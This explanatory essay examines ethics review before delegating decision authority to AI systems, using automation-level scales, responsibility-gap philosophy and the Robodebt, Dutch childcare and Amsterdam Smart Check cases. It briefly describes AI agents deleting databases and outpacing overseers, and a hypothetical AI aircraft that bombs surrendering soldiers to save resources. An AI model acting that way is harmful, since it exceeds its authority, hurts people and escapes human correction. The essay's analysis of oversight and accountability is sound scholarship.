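# Ethics Review Before AI Systems Are Given Power to Decide

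## What does it mean to give a machine the power to decide?

An automated decision system is software that makes decisions about people or replaces part of the judgment behind them. Welfare agencies and immigration departments use such systems to grant benefits and approve applications. Companies have begun to use AI agents, which plan and carry out several steps with tools such as email, code or payments. The organisation that uses a system is its deployer. The deployer can use the software only for advice or give it decision authority, which is standing permission to settle matters that affect others without someone else having to agree first. Delegation means giving that permission while remaining answerable for the result.

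An ethics review is a structured examination, carried out before approval, of whether a proposed use of an AI system is justified, fair and accountable, and under what conditions. People disagree about whether deployers need one before they delegate decisions, since most already test their software and take legal advice. The dispute is hard to follow without understanding what the deployer hands over, partly because a system can gain authority that nobody formally gave it.

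A hypothetical town's benefits office wants software to decide housing benefit claims. A tenant states her rent, her income, her savings and who lives with her. A caseworker checks the claim against public records, decides it and sends a letter, and the tenant can appeal. The office has a backlog, and a vendor offers a program trained on ten years of past decisions. Real offices resemble this one. Herøy kommune, a Norwegian municipality, receives housing benefit claims and checks them against data from the population register, the tax administration and the national welfare agency. The Norwegian State Housing Bank then makes the formal decision, which the applicant has three weeks to appeal. So one body may prepare the facts of a claim while another decides it, and software could be used at either step.

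### Capability, autonomy and authority

Capability is what a system can do, usually measured by its score on test tasks. For example, benefits software might work out the right amount on 97 of 100 test claims. Autonomy is how far the system can act without human help, such as working through the night's claims without anyone prompting it. Authority is what the system is allowed to decide. The benefits software has more authority if its letters go straight to tenants than if they wait for a caseworker's signature, and the office can change which of these happens without changing the code.

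Trumpler, Furlan de Assis and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment*, similarly distinguish authority, which determines which decisions an agent may make, from autonomy, which describes how independently it carries them out. They also ran AI agents through a simulated supply chain and found only a weak link between an agent's autonomy and its company's costs. More autonomy helped firms far from the customer but hurt those close to the customer.

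In practice, people confuse the three. The survey *Defining AI Agents* (2026) found that most evaluations of agents' autonomy rely on capability benchmarks, as though a more capable system must also be more autonomous. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) argues that the two are separate. It defines autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without user involvement, which makes autonomy a design choice. A very capable agent that must consult its user before every step has little autonomy, while a simple one that processes calculations unwatched in the background has a lot. However, the paper's proposed measurement doesn't fully separate autonomy from capability. The agent first attempts a task alone, then receives more human help each round until it succeeds, so the procedure can't distinguish an agent that asks for help because it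 needs it from one that asks because its developers made it ask.

The case for separating authority from capability is easiest to see in ordinary employment, where a junior caseworker may be able to decide a difficult claim but still need a supervisor's signature. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026), written by staff at the oil company ExxonMobil, applies the same reasoning to software. It describes an approach under which a capability assessment sets the upper limit on what a system could be allowed to do, and a separate decision, based on risk, reversibility and accountability, sets what it is actually allowed to do. The paper describes two systems that the company deliberately keeps below their limit.

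The first of these systems finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It could plan and run the whole repair alone, but a person approves the consequential steps because a bad repair can corrupt every system that draws on the data. The second helps engineers who review about 20,000 field reports a year. It could carry out tasks, but the company only lets it advise, because nobody can check its conclusions against an independent record and a wrongly sized piece of equipment cannot be removed once it is down the well. This is a company's account of its own practice, with no comparison against other settings. It is evidence that a company can separate what a system is able to do from what it is allowed to do, but little evidence that ExxonMobil picked the right levels of authority.

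Reversibility also applies to the benefits office, but correcting a decision there doesn't always undo the harm. The town can repay an underpaid tenant with a single transfer and still be unable to return the flat she lost in the meantime.

### From advice to unsupervised decision

Descriptions of how much a machine decides usually start from a ten-level scale in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a review of how people steer underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms from a distance. The table lists the levels in a shortened version of the wording later writers tend to use, alongside examples from the benefits office.

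| Level | What the computer does | In the benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | A caseworker decides from the file |
| 2–3 | Lists all the options (2), or narrows them to a few (3) | The screen shows the outcomes that the rules allow |
| 4 | Suggests one option | "Approve, full amount" |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | The letter goes out once a caseworker clicks |
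| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts | The letter goes out after two days unless a caseworker stops it |
| 7–9 | Acts, then tells the person always (7), on request (8), or when the computer's own rules call for it (9) | Caseworkers see decisions afterwards, or some of them |
| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person | No caseworker sees the claim |

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces a line from the scale to the levels that regulators and carmakers use for self-driving cars, and then to recent schemes that define stages for AI agents.

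The important step for authority is from level 5 to level 6. At level 5, which people call having a human in the loop, a person must approve each decision before it takes effect. Level 6 is human supervision with a veto, so a decision takes effect unless a person stops it. The two can look almost identical on a caseworker's screen, but if the caseworker is ill for a week, no decisions go out at level 5 and all of them go out at level 6. Decision authority means settling a matter without someone else having to agree first, so a system at level 6 already has it, and the veto is a check on authority the office has delegated. From level 7 upwards the delegation is full, and people can only correct what the system has already done.

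*Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*, by Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan, describes two modes for the American Patriot missile battery: a semi-automatic mode, in which an operator had to approve each launch, and an automatic mode, in which the operator had roughly 15 seconds to reject the computer's decision. Crews usually left it in automatic. The radar was known to show false targets when other Patriot batteries were near, and 15 seconds was too short to identify these or to check by other means whether an aircraft was friendly. Within eleven days in March and April 2003, Patriot missiles shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, and an American F-16 pilot fired on a Patriot battery whose radar had locked onto him. Cummings and colleagues report that problems in the automatic mode were believed to have led to these incidents. They also report that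 the Army admitted it had no standard for Patriot training, so the short time for a veto was not the only problem.

To use a veto, a person needs enough information to judge the decision, as well as a way to stop it. Sheridan, in a text for the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, divides supervision into six functions: planning, programming, monitoring, diagnosing problems, intervening, and learning from experience. A caseworker with two days and a "stop" button can intervene, but she cannot diagnose problems if the screen shows only names and amounts.

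The ten levels also combine several stages of a task in a single scale. As Cummings and colleagues note, Parasuraman and others proposed in 2000 to split a task into acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out, each with its own level of automation. The benefits office might let software collect all the income records unaided but only suggest the outcome. That is a modest level of automation on the 1978 scale, about level 4. But if the software takes the wrong person's income from the tax register, its suggestion will be wrong and will look well supported.

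### Advice that works as a decision

De facto delegation occurs when a system officially only advises but people almost always follow its advice. No one signs a document transferring authority, and on paper a caseworker still decides each claim.

Santoro (2026), in *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?*, argues that delegating decisions to AI is already common in government. He says that people often review a system's outputs only at the end of the process, after earlier choices about objectives and data have shaped them. His examples include a system that produces risk scores for child welfare screening in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, and software that adjusts traffic signals in Los Angeles and New York. He says that such tools function "as a form of delegated authority". This description fits the traffic signals well, since they change without anyone's approval. Whether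 it fits the risk scores depends on how staff use them, which an opinion article cannot establish.

Canada's immigration department, Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC), runs a tool that flags applications matching patterns from confirmed past misuse of its programmes. One edition of its briefing note *AI and Automation for Immigration Decisions* describes a two-step process with a human in the loop, meant to guard against the risk that officers refuse an application simply because an automated system flagged it. Critics of the department's visa processing think automation influences decisions earlier. New Canadian Media's *Canada says a human always decides your visa* reports on a study, supported by immigration lawyers' experience, that describes automated sorting as shaping outcomes long before an officer signs a refusal. According to the Prince Albert Daily Herald's reprint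 of the article, the researchers are at the University of Toronto, and applicants say they often cannot tell whether their case was sorted. IRCC maintains that officers control every final decision. Both accounts could be true, because an officer can control the final step of a process after earlier steps have mostly settled the result.

Caseworkers may formally decide claims while the software decides them in practice, but a high rate of agreement does not prove this de facto delegation. If caseworkers accept 98 of 100 recommendations, the software may be good and they may agree after reading the file, or they may have stopped reading. To find out which, the office could have caseworkers decide a sample of claims before they see the recommendations, then compare the two.

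### Four jobs for the benefits software

Suppose the office receives 1,000 claims a month, of which caseworkers approve 800 and refuse 200. The office could give the software any of four jobs.

It could have the software rank the claims, so that caseworkers open the urgent or the simple ones first. Ranking determines who waits, even though it looks like clerical work and settles no claim. A tenant at the bottom of a long queue may fall behind on her rent before anyone decides her claim. Trumpler and colleagues count prioritising information as a form of delegated authority in its own right.

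The software could recommend an outcome for each claim. Caseworkers formally keep the authority to decide, but how much they keep in practice depends on how much time they have and whether disagreeing takes extra work. A form that requires a written reason for departing from the recommendation, but not for following it, will push them towards agreement.

The office could also limit the software to approvals. IRCC does this with applications to extend a visit. According to its *Advanced analytics and automation for processing applications*, the tool approves eligibility in the most routine cases and sends the rest to officers, without refusing or recommending refusal, and an officer does all the security and criminal checks. IRCC's *Uses of technology across the department* describes a similar split for visitor visas from abroad, in which the software approves the eligibility of routine applications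 and an officer assesses admissibility and makes the final decision. The 2025 edition of IRCC's *AI and Automation for Immigration Decisions* states the general policy that models approve straightforward cases and never refuse anyone automatically.

Letting the software only approve claims is attractive because its own mistakes fall on the town, which pays money it did not owe, rather than on a tenant. But the design still affects tenants whose claims it doesn't approve. Suppose 200 of 1,000 claims deserve refusal, and the software approves 600 of the others. Caseworkers then see only 400 claims, and the share they refuse rises from one in five to one in two. A caseworker who refuses half her files may start to expect refusals, and she knows that the software did not approve any of the files she sees. IRCC says that officers still approve most of the applications its tool passes on, which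 suggests that the effect need not be ruinous.

Finally, the office could let the software refuse applications as well. NAV, the Norwegian welfare agency, does this for some benefits. Its system checks each application against the legal criteria and grants it if they are met. If they aren't, the system sometimes denies the application wholly or in part and sometimes alerts a caseworker. Applicants have the right to have a caseworker assess the application and to express their view. This puts human review at the end of the process and leaves the applicant to request it. Tenants who have trouble reading official letters may need this safeguard most, but they will probably use it less than tenants who read them easily.

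### How an ethics review differs from other checks

Before the benefits office switches on any system, it will probably commission several assessments, and it may well think that together they amount to an ethics review. Each addresses a different question.

Accuracy testing measures how often the output matches some standard, and the standard available for this software is ten years of past decisions. If caseworkers in those years were wrongly strict with self-employed tenants, a program that copies their strictness will score well. A security check tests whether someone could break in, leak the claims or feed the system false data. A well-protected program would pass it even if it treated self-employed tenants badly.

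A legal opinion addresses whether the office may do this under current law. The Norwegian data protection authority, Datatilsynet, considered legality and fairness separately when it examined NAV's use of AI to support decisions about which people need follow-up. It concluded that NAV had a legal basis for using the tool as support, but was uncertain whether that basis also covered using personal information to develop it. On fairness, NAV may have to process more personal information about the people it wants to protect in order to find out whether the model discriminates, and establishing that the tool is lawful does not by itself resolve this difficulty.

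An audit after deployment examines what the system has actually done. This provides better evidence than any forecast, but by then the letters announcing the system's decisions have gone out. Santoro thinks audits come too late for this reason, and adds that many troubling outcomes arise when a system works exactly as its designers intended, so an auditor looking for malfunctions finds none.

The ethics review examines whether the office should hand over this decision at all, and on what terms. It draws on the other checks and overlaps with them considerably. A good legal opinion covers discrimination, and a good accuracy test reports errors separately for different groups of tenants. IRCC says that before a model goes into use, it reviews whether the model is equitable, explainable, protective of privacy and technically sound, which combines several of these questions. An office with thorough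 lawyers and testers might reasonably wonder what an ethics review adds.

The remaining questions are mostly about how to choose between outcomes that testing can count but not compare. Suppose the approve-only software approves any claim that scores above a threshold. At a strict setting it approves 500 claims a month, 5 of them wrongly, and at a looser one it approves 700, 21 of them wrongly. Testing provides these figures, and the law may permit either setting. Someone still has to decide, and defend, whether getting money to 200 more households at once is worth 16 more wrong payments, and whether the town will later demand that money back from tenants who did nothing wrong. If nobody raises these questions, the vendor settles them by choosing the default setting.

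## Why review the ethics before the handover rather than after?

The benefits office could keep the vendor's default settings for a year and then hold its ethics review. It would have twelve months of real decisions to examine instead of forecasts, and if the software worked well, the office would have lost no time. Anyone who wants the review first has to explain why the office shouldn't wait for that better evidence.

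### What can happen during the wait

A single fault can reach far more people through software than through a caseworker. If one caseworker misunderstands how self-employed tenants report their income, a colleague may get it right, and eventually the two will discuss it. Software with the same error applies it to every self-employed tenant. Suppose 120 of the office's 1,000 monthly claims come from self-employed people and the software wrongly refuses half of them. Over a year, it would wrongly refuse 720 claims. Australia's Robodebt scheme repeated a fault this way nationwide, automatically raising unlawful debts against welfare recipients.

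However, repetition also makes a fault easier to repair. The office can correct one program more easily than it can retrain forty caseworkers, and it can rerun old claims to find everyone it wronged. Repetition is therefore a reason to find faults early, but prior review is only one way to do that. The argument for prior review is stronger where correction comes too late for the person affected, as when a rerun shows that a tenant should have kept the flat she has already lost. *The accountability vacuum* (Medsker and Virmani, 2026) points out that AI agents already delete databases, advise patients and generate legal documents, that wrong outputs can't simply be taken back, and that agents act faster than human overseers can intercept them.

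The office also owes tenants reasons. Kiener (2024), in *AI and Responsibility*, distinguishes answering for a decision from describing what caused it. "Your claim scored 0.43 and the threshold is 0.5" describes a cause, whereas an answer gives the considerations that justified the decision. If nobody at the office thought before launch about why the threshold should be 0.5, an official who offers the tenant a reason a year later is making one up. Santoro says officials can make political as well as administrative errors, by failing to define and authorise trade-offs such as equity against efficiency. Residents then complain to elected politicians about priorities that someone fixed during the design. This argument has little force where a claim depends on a published income limit, since the rule itself supplies the reason, but it has more where a model weighs dozens of details that no rule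 mentions.

### The responsibility gap

Another reason to review first is that once the machine decides, there may be nobody to hold responsible. Matthias (2004) named this problem in *The responsibility gap*. He starts from the ordinary idea that we can justly hold people responsible only for what they control, which means that they knew the relevant facts and could have chosen differently. With most machines, the maker passes control to the operator through the operating manual. Someone who burns down his house with an ordinary candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the maker is responsible, because people who know how to use a candle don't expect it to explode.

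Matthias thinks that machines which learn break this arrangement. In one example, the lifts in an office tower adjust to passenger traffic by trial and error, and one leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour. He misses a meeting, at great cost to his firm. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted this, because the system had changed its own parameters since delivery. It also couldn't have removed such errors in advance, because the system learns by making them. Requiring an expert to check every output often doesn't solve the problem. Matthias describes a program that diagnoses lung cancer in places with no experienced pathologist to check its results. He concludes that for a growing class of machine actions nobody has enough control to take responsibility, and that blaming someone anyway would be unjust. He still thinks modern societies need these machines and doesn't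 propose giving them up.

The benefits software fits this description only partly. If the office freezes the program once it has been trained on past decisions, it won't change in use, and staff can test it on old claims before launch. They may still be unable to say why it refuses a particular claim, but they are in a better position than the lift manufacturer. If the vendor retrains it every month on the program's own recent decisions, it fits the description much better.

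Sparrow (2007) applies the argument to war in *Killer Robots*. He imagines an AI-controlled aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons, perhaps because it calculates that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge. The programmers may have warned the buyers that the system could attack the wrong targets, and they couldn't predict what it would choose after learning from experience. The commanding officer accepted a risk, as officers do when they order artillery fire. But the more the weapon itself chooses its targets, the more she takes the blame for decisions she didn't control. We could hold the machine responsible only if we could punish it, and Sparrow doubts that it could suffer in a way that would count as punishment.

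Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers. Child soldiers act too independently for their commanders to control them, but they can't be held morally responsible for what they do. In his view, a just war requires that someone can be held responsible for each death. He considers this the least respect we owe an enemy, and says grieving relatives are entitled to know who made the decision and why. Using the weapons would therefore be unfair either to the people they kill or to the officer who takes the blame. Sparrow limits the argument to weapons with substantial autonomy, and says that those in use when he wrote still resembled other long-range weapons that may go astray.

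### Replies to the gap

In *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, Himmelreich (2019) defines a responsibility gap as a case where something that can act but cannot bear moral responsibility does a thing, nobody is responsible for it, and a human who had done it would have been. He denies that a lack of control frees a commander who sends an autonomous drone from responsibility. On his account, a person controls an outcome if she could give an order such that the outcome would occur in all relevantly similar situations if she gave it, and would not occur if she didn't. The commander does not control whether the drone bombs a particular target, but she does control whether anyone faces the risk of a wrongful bombing, because that risk exists only if she sends the drone.

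Matthias had considered knowledge of this kind and dismissed it. In a footnote he grants that we might know that 97% of lifts run close to their best performance, but says that such a figure doesn't rule out errors and so doesn't help us assign responsibility. Himmelreich seems to have the stronger argument. A benefits manager who switches on software knowing that it will wrong about thirty tenants a month can't excuse herself by saying she didn't know which thirty. We don't accept that excuse from a factory owner who runs a production line with a known accident rate.

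But to be responsible, the manager also has to know about the thirty. Himmelreich discusses control and deliberately sets aside what a responsible person must know, so a manager who was never told the error rate could still plead ignorance. A review before launch makes that plea much harder, because it gives the person who decides an estimate of the risk. Prior review can do a good deal to close the responsibility gap if Himmelreich is right, but little if Matthias is right, since no estimate gives anyone control over individual decisions.

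Tigard (2021), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, denies that technology creates a responsibility gap. Danaher (2022) summarises his reasoning in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*. If we can trace the harm to people, we can hold them responsible. If we can't, and the machine is not a fit subject for blame, the demand for someone to blame is misplaced. The first half is persuasive, but the second will not satisfy a tenant who has been refused by a machine. She can reasonably complain that there is no one to blame, when a human caseworker would have had to answer for the same refusal.

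Tigard also relies on the idea that responsibility includes more than blame. According to the overview article *Responsibility Gaps*, he suggests that giving reasons can deal with some cases where nobody seems accountable. *Find the Gap* quotes his remark that when we hold others to account, we often "want to see that the future is better than the past". An office that explains the mistake, pays the tenant what it owes and repairs the software may give her most of what she wants. Relatives of the surrendering soldiers in Sparrow's example would probably want a trial as well.

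Kiener thinks too many people are responsible, rather than too few. He uses the philosopher Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver still owes the family an answer, even if he can only tell them that he took every care, and walking away would be callous. Kiener concludes that people are answerable whenever they help to cause a kind of harm they were obliged to guard against. When a self-driving car crashes, that may include engineers, testers, regulators, safety consultants and the car's user. Nobody can in practice hold all of them answerable, and picking out a few would be arbitrary.

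One way to close a responsibility gap is for someone to volunteer to take responsibility. Kiener suggests that others can then hold that person answerable without injustice. Champagne and Tonkens (2015), in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose that someone of sufficiently high standing accept "blank check" responsibility for what military robots do. Porter's doctoral thesis on unforeseen harms from autonomous systems traces one form of responsibility to the people who decided to delegate. This suggests that the official who approves the software is the natural volunteer.

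These replies strengthen the case for reviewing first. Before launch, the reviewers can withhold approval until a named official accepts responsibility, whereas after a disaster each contributor has a reason to blame another. Sparrow might object that volunteering doesn't make it fair to punish someone for a decision she never controlled. That objection is serious if the penalty is prison, but weaker if the official only has to explain herself and put things right.

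### Foresight, delay and publicity

Reviewers who meet before launch have to guess at effects that nobody has seen. David Collingridge described this difficulty, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, its users can change it easily but don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on it that change is slow and expensive. In the benefits office's first year, nobody can say whether landlords will turn away tenants whose claims the software tends to delay. In the fifth year the answer may be obvious, but the experienced caseworkers have left and the payment system needs the software's output. Matthias's argument adds to the problem, because reviewers can't reliably assess a system in advance if nobody can predict its behaviour.

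Yet the dilemma is just as strong an argument against waiting, because by the time of a late review, it has become expensive for the office to act on the findings. Collingridge favoured decisions that people can reverse without great expense if they turn out badly. Reviewers can make the handover reversible without predicting much, by requiring the office to keep enough caseworkers to take the claims back, put an exit clause in the vendor's contract and stop the software from learning in use. They can also detect some faults in advance. For example, they could check the training data for any past strictness towards self-employed tenants.

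Delaying the handover also harms people. Suppose caseworkers decide 6% of claims wrongly and the software would decide 3% wrongly. In an office with 1,000 claims a month, a three-month review then leads to 90 more wrong decisions than the software would have made, and the backlog remains. The human process also can't be relied on to make responsibility clear. *Responsibility Gaps* recounts the case of a ferry that sank in the English Channel on 6 March 1987, drowning nearly two hundred people. The official inquiry found the company extremely sloppy, but the courts gave no one a penalty that seemed proportionate to the loss.

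This objection relies on the 3% figure, which the office doesn't know to be true, because a test against past decisions counts the software as correct when it copies caseworkers' mistakes. During the wait, the office can also run the software in shadow mode, where it processes real claims but caseworkers still decide them and its output has no effect. The objection is sound, and the review should be short, when there is already good independent evidence that a system performs better than the people it would replace and its mistakes are easy to undo.

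Critics also say that ethics review is often public relations, which they call ethics washing. An organisation commissions a review from people it pays, publishes the favourable parts and shows them to regulators to argue that it needs no further rules. Critics often make this charge against company ethics boards. Such a review can be worse than none, because it reassures people who would otherwise have objected.

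The best reply is that the charge applies to reviews that could never have ended in refusal. Outsiders can often identify these by asking whether the reviewers had power to stop the launch, whether they ever used it, and whether the organisation published the conditions they set. Even a weak review may leave a record of what managers knew, which a tenant's lawyer can later use, but managers who expect this have a reason to keep the record vague.

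### A worked sum

The arguments about harm and delay are partly about quantities, so a simple sum can help to compare them. A prior review pays when

p × q × n × h > cost of the review + cost of the delay

where p is the chance that the system has a serious fault, q is the chance that the review finds it, n is the number of wrongful decisions before anyone would otherwise discover it, and h is the harm of each wrongful decision.

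In an example with invented figures, a national agency decides 10,000 benefit claims a month. It estimates a 0.1 chance of a serious fault, a 0.5 chance that a review would find it, and $500 of harm from each wrongful decision. The fault would make one decision in ten wrongful, or 1,000 a month. If it stayed hidden for twenty months, it would cause 20,000 wrongful decisions, and the expected gain from the review would be 0.1 × 0.5 × 20,000 × $500 = $500,000. If complaints and monitoring exposed it after two months, it would cause 2,000 wrongful decisions, and the expected gain would be $50,000.

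Suppose the review itself costs $100,000 and sound software would cut the caseworkers' error rate from 6% to 3%. Each month of delay then leads to 300 avoidable errors, or $150,000 in harm.

| Wrongful decisions before discovery | Expected gain | Net result, one-month review | Net result, three-month review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | $500,000 | +$250,000 | −$50,000 |
| 2,000 | $50,000 | −$200,000 | −$500,000 |

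On these figures, the length of the review matters more than its fee, and the review loses most of its value if problems are detected quickly after launch. The agency might do better to spend some of the money on monitoring. The town's benefits office has a tenth as many claims, so it would gain less from a review. But if the vendor sells the same program to forty towns, one shared review could protect tenants in all of them.

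The sum assumes that the agency will repair any fault the review finds, and it leaves out the chance that reviewers wrongly block a good system. The values of p and q are guesses, and q depends heavily on who the reviewers are and what the vendor lets them see. An average harm of $500 could describe a thousand late payments or a handful of evictions, which most people would not treat as equal. The agency pays for the review while claimants suffer most of the harm, so an agency that counts only its own costs will review too little. The sum also leaves out whether anyone can tell a claimant why she lost her benefit or will take responsibility for the decision.

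### Decisions that no review should approve

Some people think that certain decisions, above all killing and criminal punishment, should never be delegated to a machine, however well it performs. No value of p or h would change their minds, because they object to the delegation itself.

Sparrow's argument from responsibility leads to this view for highly autonomous weapons, at least for the foreseeable future. In a later article, *Robots and Respect*, he claims that autonomous weapons fail to convey respect for enemy soldiers, or even convey disrespect. *Robots and Respect: A Response to Robert Sparrow* (2016), published in the same journal, objects that weapons armies already accept, such as artillery shells, convey no more respect for their victims than drones do. A critic who relies on respect may therefore have to condemn much of modern warfare.

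Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser argue instead that nobody can reduce moral reasoning to a code and that machines can't act for the right reasons. Robillard (2018), in *No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, rejects both this argument and Sparrow's, and argues that autonomous weapons are not morally problematic in principle. Even if Purves and his colleagues are right about machines, it isn't obvious that a civilian has more reason to fear a drone that spares her without acting for any reason than a soldier who shoots her for a bad reason.

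Criminal punishment is a similar case. A sentence takes away a person's money or liberty and also condemns her on behalf of a community, and it is doubtful that software can condemn anyone. The defendant can also reasonably expect to hear reasons from someone who considered them and could have decided otherwise. But judges make mistakes and treat similar offenders differently. If software proved fairer, an absolute ban on its use would keep some people in prison longer than they deserve so that a human could do the sentencing. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much getting the sentence right matters compared with having a human give it.

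A ban also has to define what counts as delegation. Sparrow describes systems that interpret radar data for fighter pilots and mark each object as friend or foe. The pilot decides whether to fire but relies on the system to identify the target. A judge who almost always adopts a program's recommended sentence is in much the same position. A ban that covered only the final decision would allow both arrangements.

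## What happened where reviews were skipped, ignored or heeded?

Three cases test parts of this argument. Australia's government automated the recovery of welfare debts, although one of its departments had legal advice against the method. The Dutch government used risk profiles to look for fraud in childcare benefits. The city of Amsterdam spent years reviewing a model for screening welfare applications, tried it on real applicants and then dropped it.

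These cases are not a representative sample. The two national schemes became famous because they went badly, and Amsterdam's project because the city gave journalists its code. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* acknowledges that earlier reporting on such systems, including Lighthouse's own, covered the worst of them. An agency that skips a review and has no trouble afterwards doesn't face a public inquiry, and a project that reviewers stop before it is built rarely makes the news. We therefore can't use these cases to estimate how often a review prevents harm, or how often the lack of one causes it. They can show what is possible, such as a scheme continuing for years after lawyers have found its central fault.

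### Robodebt

Australia pays income support fortnightly, and recipients report their earnings for each fortnight. From late 2014, the Department of Human Services (DHS), which made the payments, developed an automated way to find people who had reported too little. *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the National Anti-Corruption Commission's report on the conduct of six people involved, describes the process. The system took a person's annual income from tax records, spread it evenly over the year's fortnights and compared the result with what she had reported. If the average was higher, DHS invited her to prove that she had not under-reported. If she did not, DHS demanded the money back.

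Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the first 13 fortnights of the year, or A$26,000. She then loses her job, claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights and truthfully reports no earnings. Averaging spreads the A$26,000 over all 26 fortnights, so she appears to have earned A$1,000 in each fortnight she was on benefits. If the benefit fell by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight (an invented rule), she would appear to owe A$450 for each of those 13 fortnights, or A$5,850 in total, although she owes nothing.

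The method works for someone who earns the same amount all year. According to an Austaxpolicy article on research for the later public inquiry, such steady earnings are unlikely for people without standard full-time hours, particularly students, whose academic year doesn't match the tax year.

The debt took effect unless someone stopped it, much as at level 6 of the 1978 scale. But the recipient had to stop it herself, and she might need payslips from years earlier to do so, because the scheme went back to the 2010–11 tax year.

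A public inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), examined several checks that might have ended the scheme but "did not or could not". These checks included government lawyers, an appeals tribunal, the information commissioner and the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government agencies.

The lawyers identified the problem before the scheme began. According to the Law Society Journal, the Department of Social Services (DSS) sought legal advice on the proposal and learned in November 2014 that income averaging "did not accord with legislation". DHS consulted lawyers three times in 2015 but never explicitly asked whether averaging was lawful, according to SBS's reporting from the inquiry's hearings. The commissioner, Catherine Holmes, said at the hearings that DSS had not given DHS its legal advice.

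Cabinet's spending committee could have stopped the scheme in March 2015. It received the plan in a package, one of 51 budget proposals from the social services portfolio. The Royal Commission found that the package mentioned neither averaging nor the legal obstacles to it, and that these omissions were apt to mislead Cabinet. It also found that Mark Withnell, a DHS general manager who was central to the drafting, knew of both. The National Anti-Corruption Commission later concluded that he had engaged in corrupt conduct by intentionally misleading DSS officers while the departments prepared the submission.

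The Ombudsman had another chance in 2017. By the end of 2016 critics were saying publicly that averaging was inaccurate and possibly unlawful, and in January DHS paused the scheme to make improvements. The scheme resumed after the Ombudsman concluded in April that it was operating lawfully. The Canberra Times reports that the Royal Commission found the Ombudsman's investigation "did more harm than good", because people who wanted the scheme to continue could use it to deflect criticism.

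The Ombudsman had seen the 2014 advice, but the Royal Commission found that the advice came with a false explanation that DHS had since changed how it would use averaging. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that an official, Serena Wilson, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. It cleared the other four people of corrupt conduct, including Scott Morrison, who was social services minister when Cabinet approved the scheme. It referred nobody for prosecution because it lacked the admissible evidence to prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt.

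The calculation in the previous section assumed that an agency would repair any fault a review found, but this did not happen in Australia. Lawyers found the fault before launch, so better foresight would have made little difference. Their advice could not stop the launch by itself, and it never reached the committee that could. A rule that Cabinet must see all legal advice on a proposal might have done more good than another assessment.

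Legality alone would not have made the scheme fair, either. DSS originally held that averaging needed a change in the law. If Parliament had made that change, the lawyers' objection would have disappeared, but the woman in the example would still have received a demand for A$5,850. The preface to the Royal Commission's report, reprinted in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), criticises how little thought anyone gave to the scheme's effect on welfare recipients. An ethics review could have raised that effect whatever the law allowed.

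The scheme ended after the Solicitor-General advised in September 2019 that aspects of averaging did not comply with social security law. DSS had received similar advice almost five years earlier. The government cancelled the debts that relied on averaging and promised to return the money it had collected. According to The New Daily (2023), it had wrongfully recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people. The inquiry heard that the scheme had led to at least three suicides.

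The Independent's *Australia agrees record payout for victims of illegal Robodebt scheme* gives the total redress as about A$2.4 billion. This includes A$1.76 billion in debts cancelled or refunded, A$112 million in damages from an earlier settlement and a further A$475 million in compensation that the government agreed to pay in September 2025, subject to court approval. The government had promoted the scheme as a way to recover A$1.7 billion.

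### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch government used an algorithm to create risk profiles that it hoped would reveal fraud in childcare benefits. Such profiling can determine whom officials suspect, even though it doesn't settle claims. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the system led to false fraud accusations against nearly 35,000 parents over six years, most of them migrants or the children of migrants.

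Any checks the government had did not prevent this. Parents could not easily expose the pattern. A mother who disputes an accusation can show that it is false, but she can't tell from her own file that most of the other accused parents are also from migrant families. The national government ran the system and had access to all the files, so it could have compared them and stopped the profiling.

Other public bodies also failed to check their models for bias. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* says that the city of Rotterdam had never tested whether its welfare fraud model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups. Journalists later found that the model was biased against women, parents and people whose first language wasn't Dutch, and the city suspended it. France's social security agency confirmed that it had never audited its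 model for bias.

The Dutch childcare scandal became public in 2019. Accusations against parents put families into debt and pushed some into poverty, and the government resigned over it in 2021. Algorithmic profiling was only part of the cause, since officials also treated the resulting suspicions as grounds for accusing parents. A review of the software alone could have missed what happened to families after it flagged them.

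### Smart Check in Amsterdam

Amsterdam began designing its own model, Smart Check, in 2019. A caseworker normally reads each welfare application and refers suspicious ones to investigators, who can request bank records, summon the applicant and sometimes visit her home without warning. These investigations can delay payments, and a city adviser told the journalists that more than half of them found no wrongdoing.

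Smart Check would take over the caseworker's first screening. It used 15 characteristics, including an applicant's assets and the number of addresses on file, to calculate a risk score. It marked for investigation any application that scored above 0.56. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find a larger share of the errors. It projected that the model would save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

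Officially, the model was only advisory. The Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, the city's public entry for the system, says that one employee would check whether a flagged application deserved investigation, another would investigate it, and a third would decide the claim. The city also planned training and written instructions to discourage staff from trusting the model too much.

The city carried out far more review than the other two governments appear to have. It completed assessments of data protection, human rights and the use of AI. Its data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all gave their approval.

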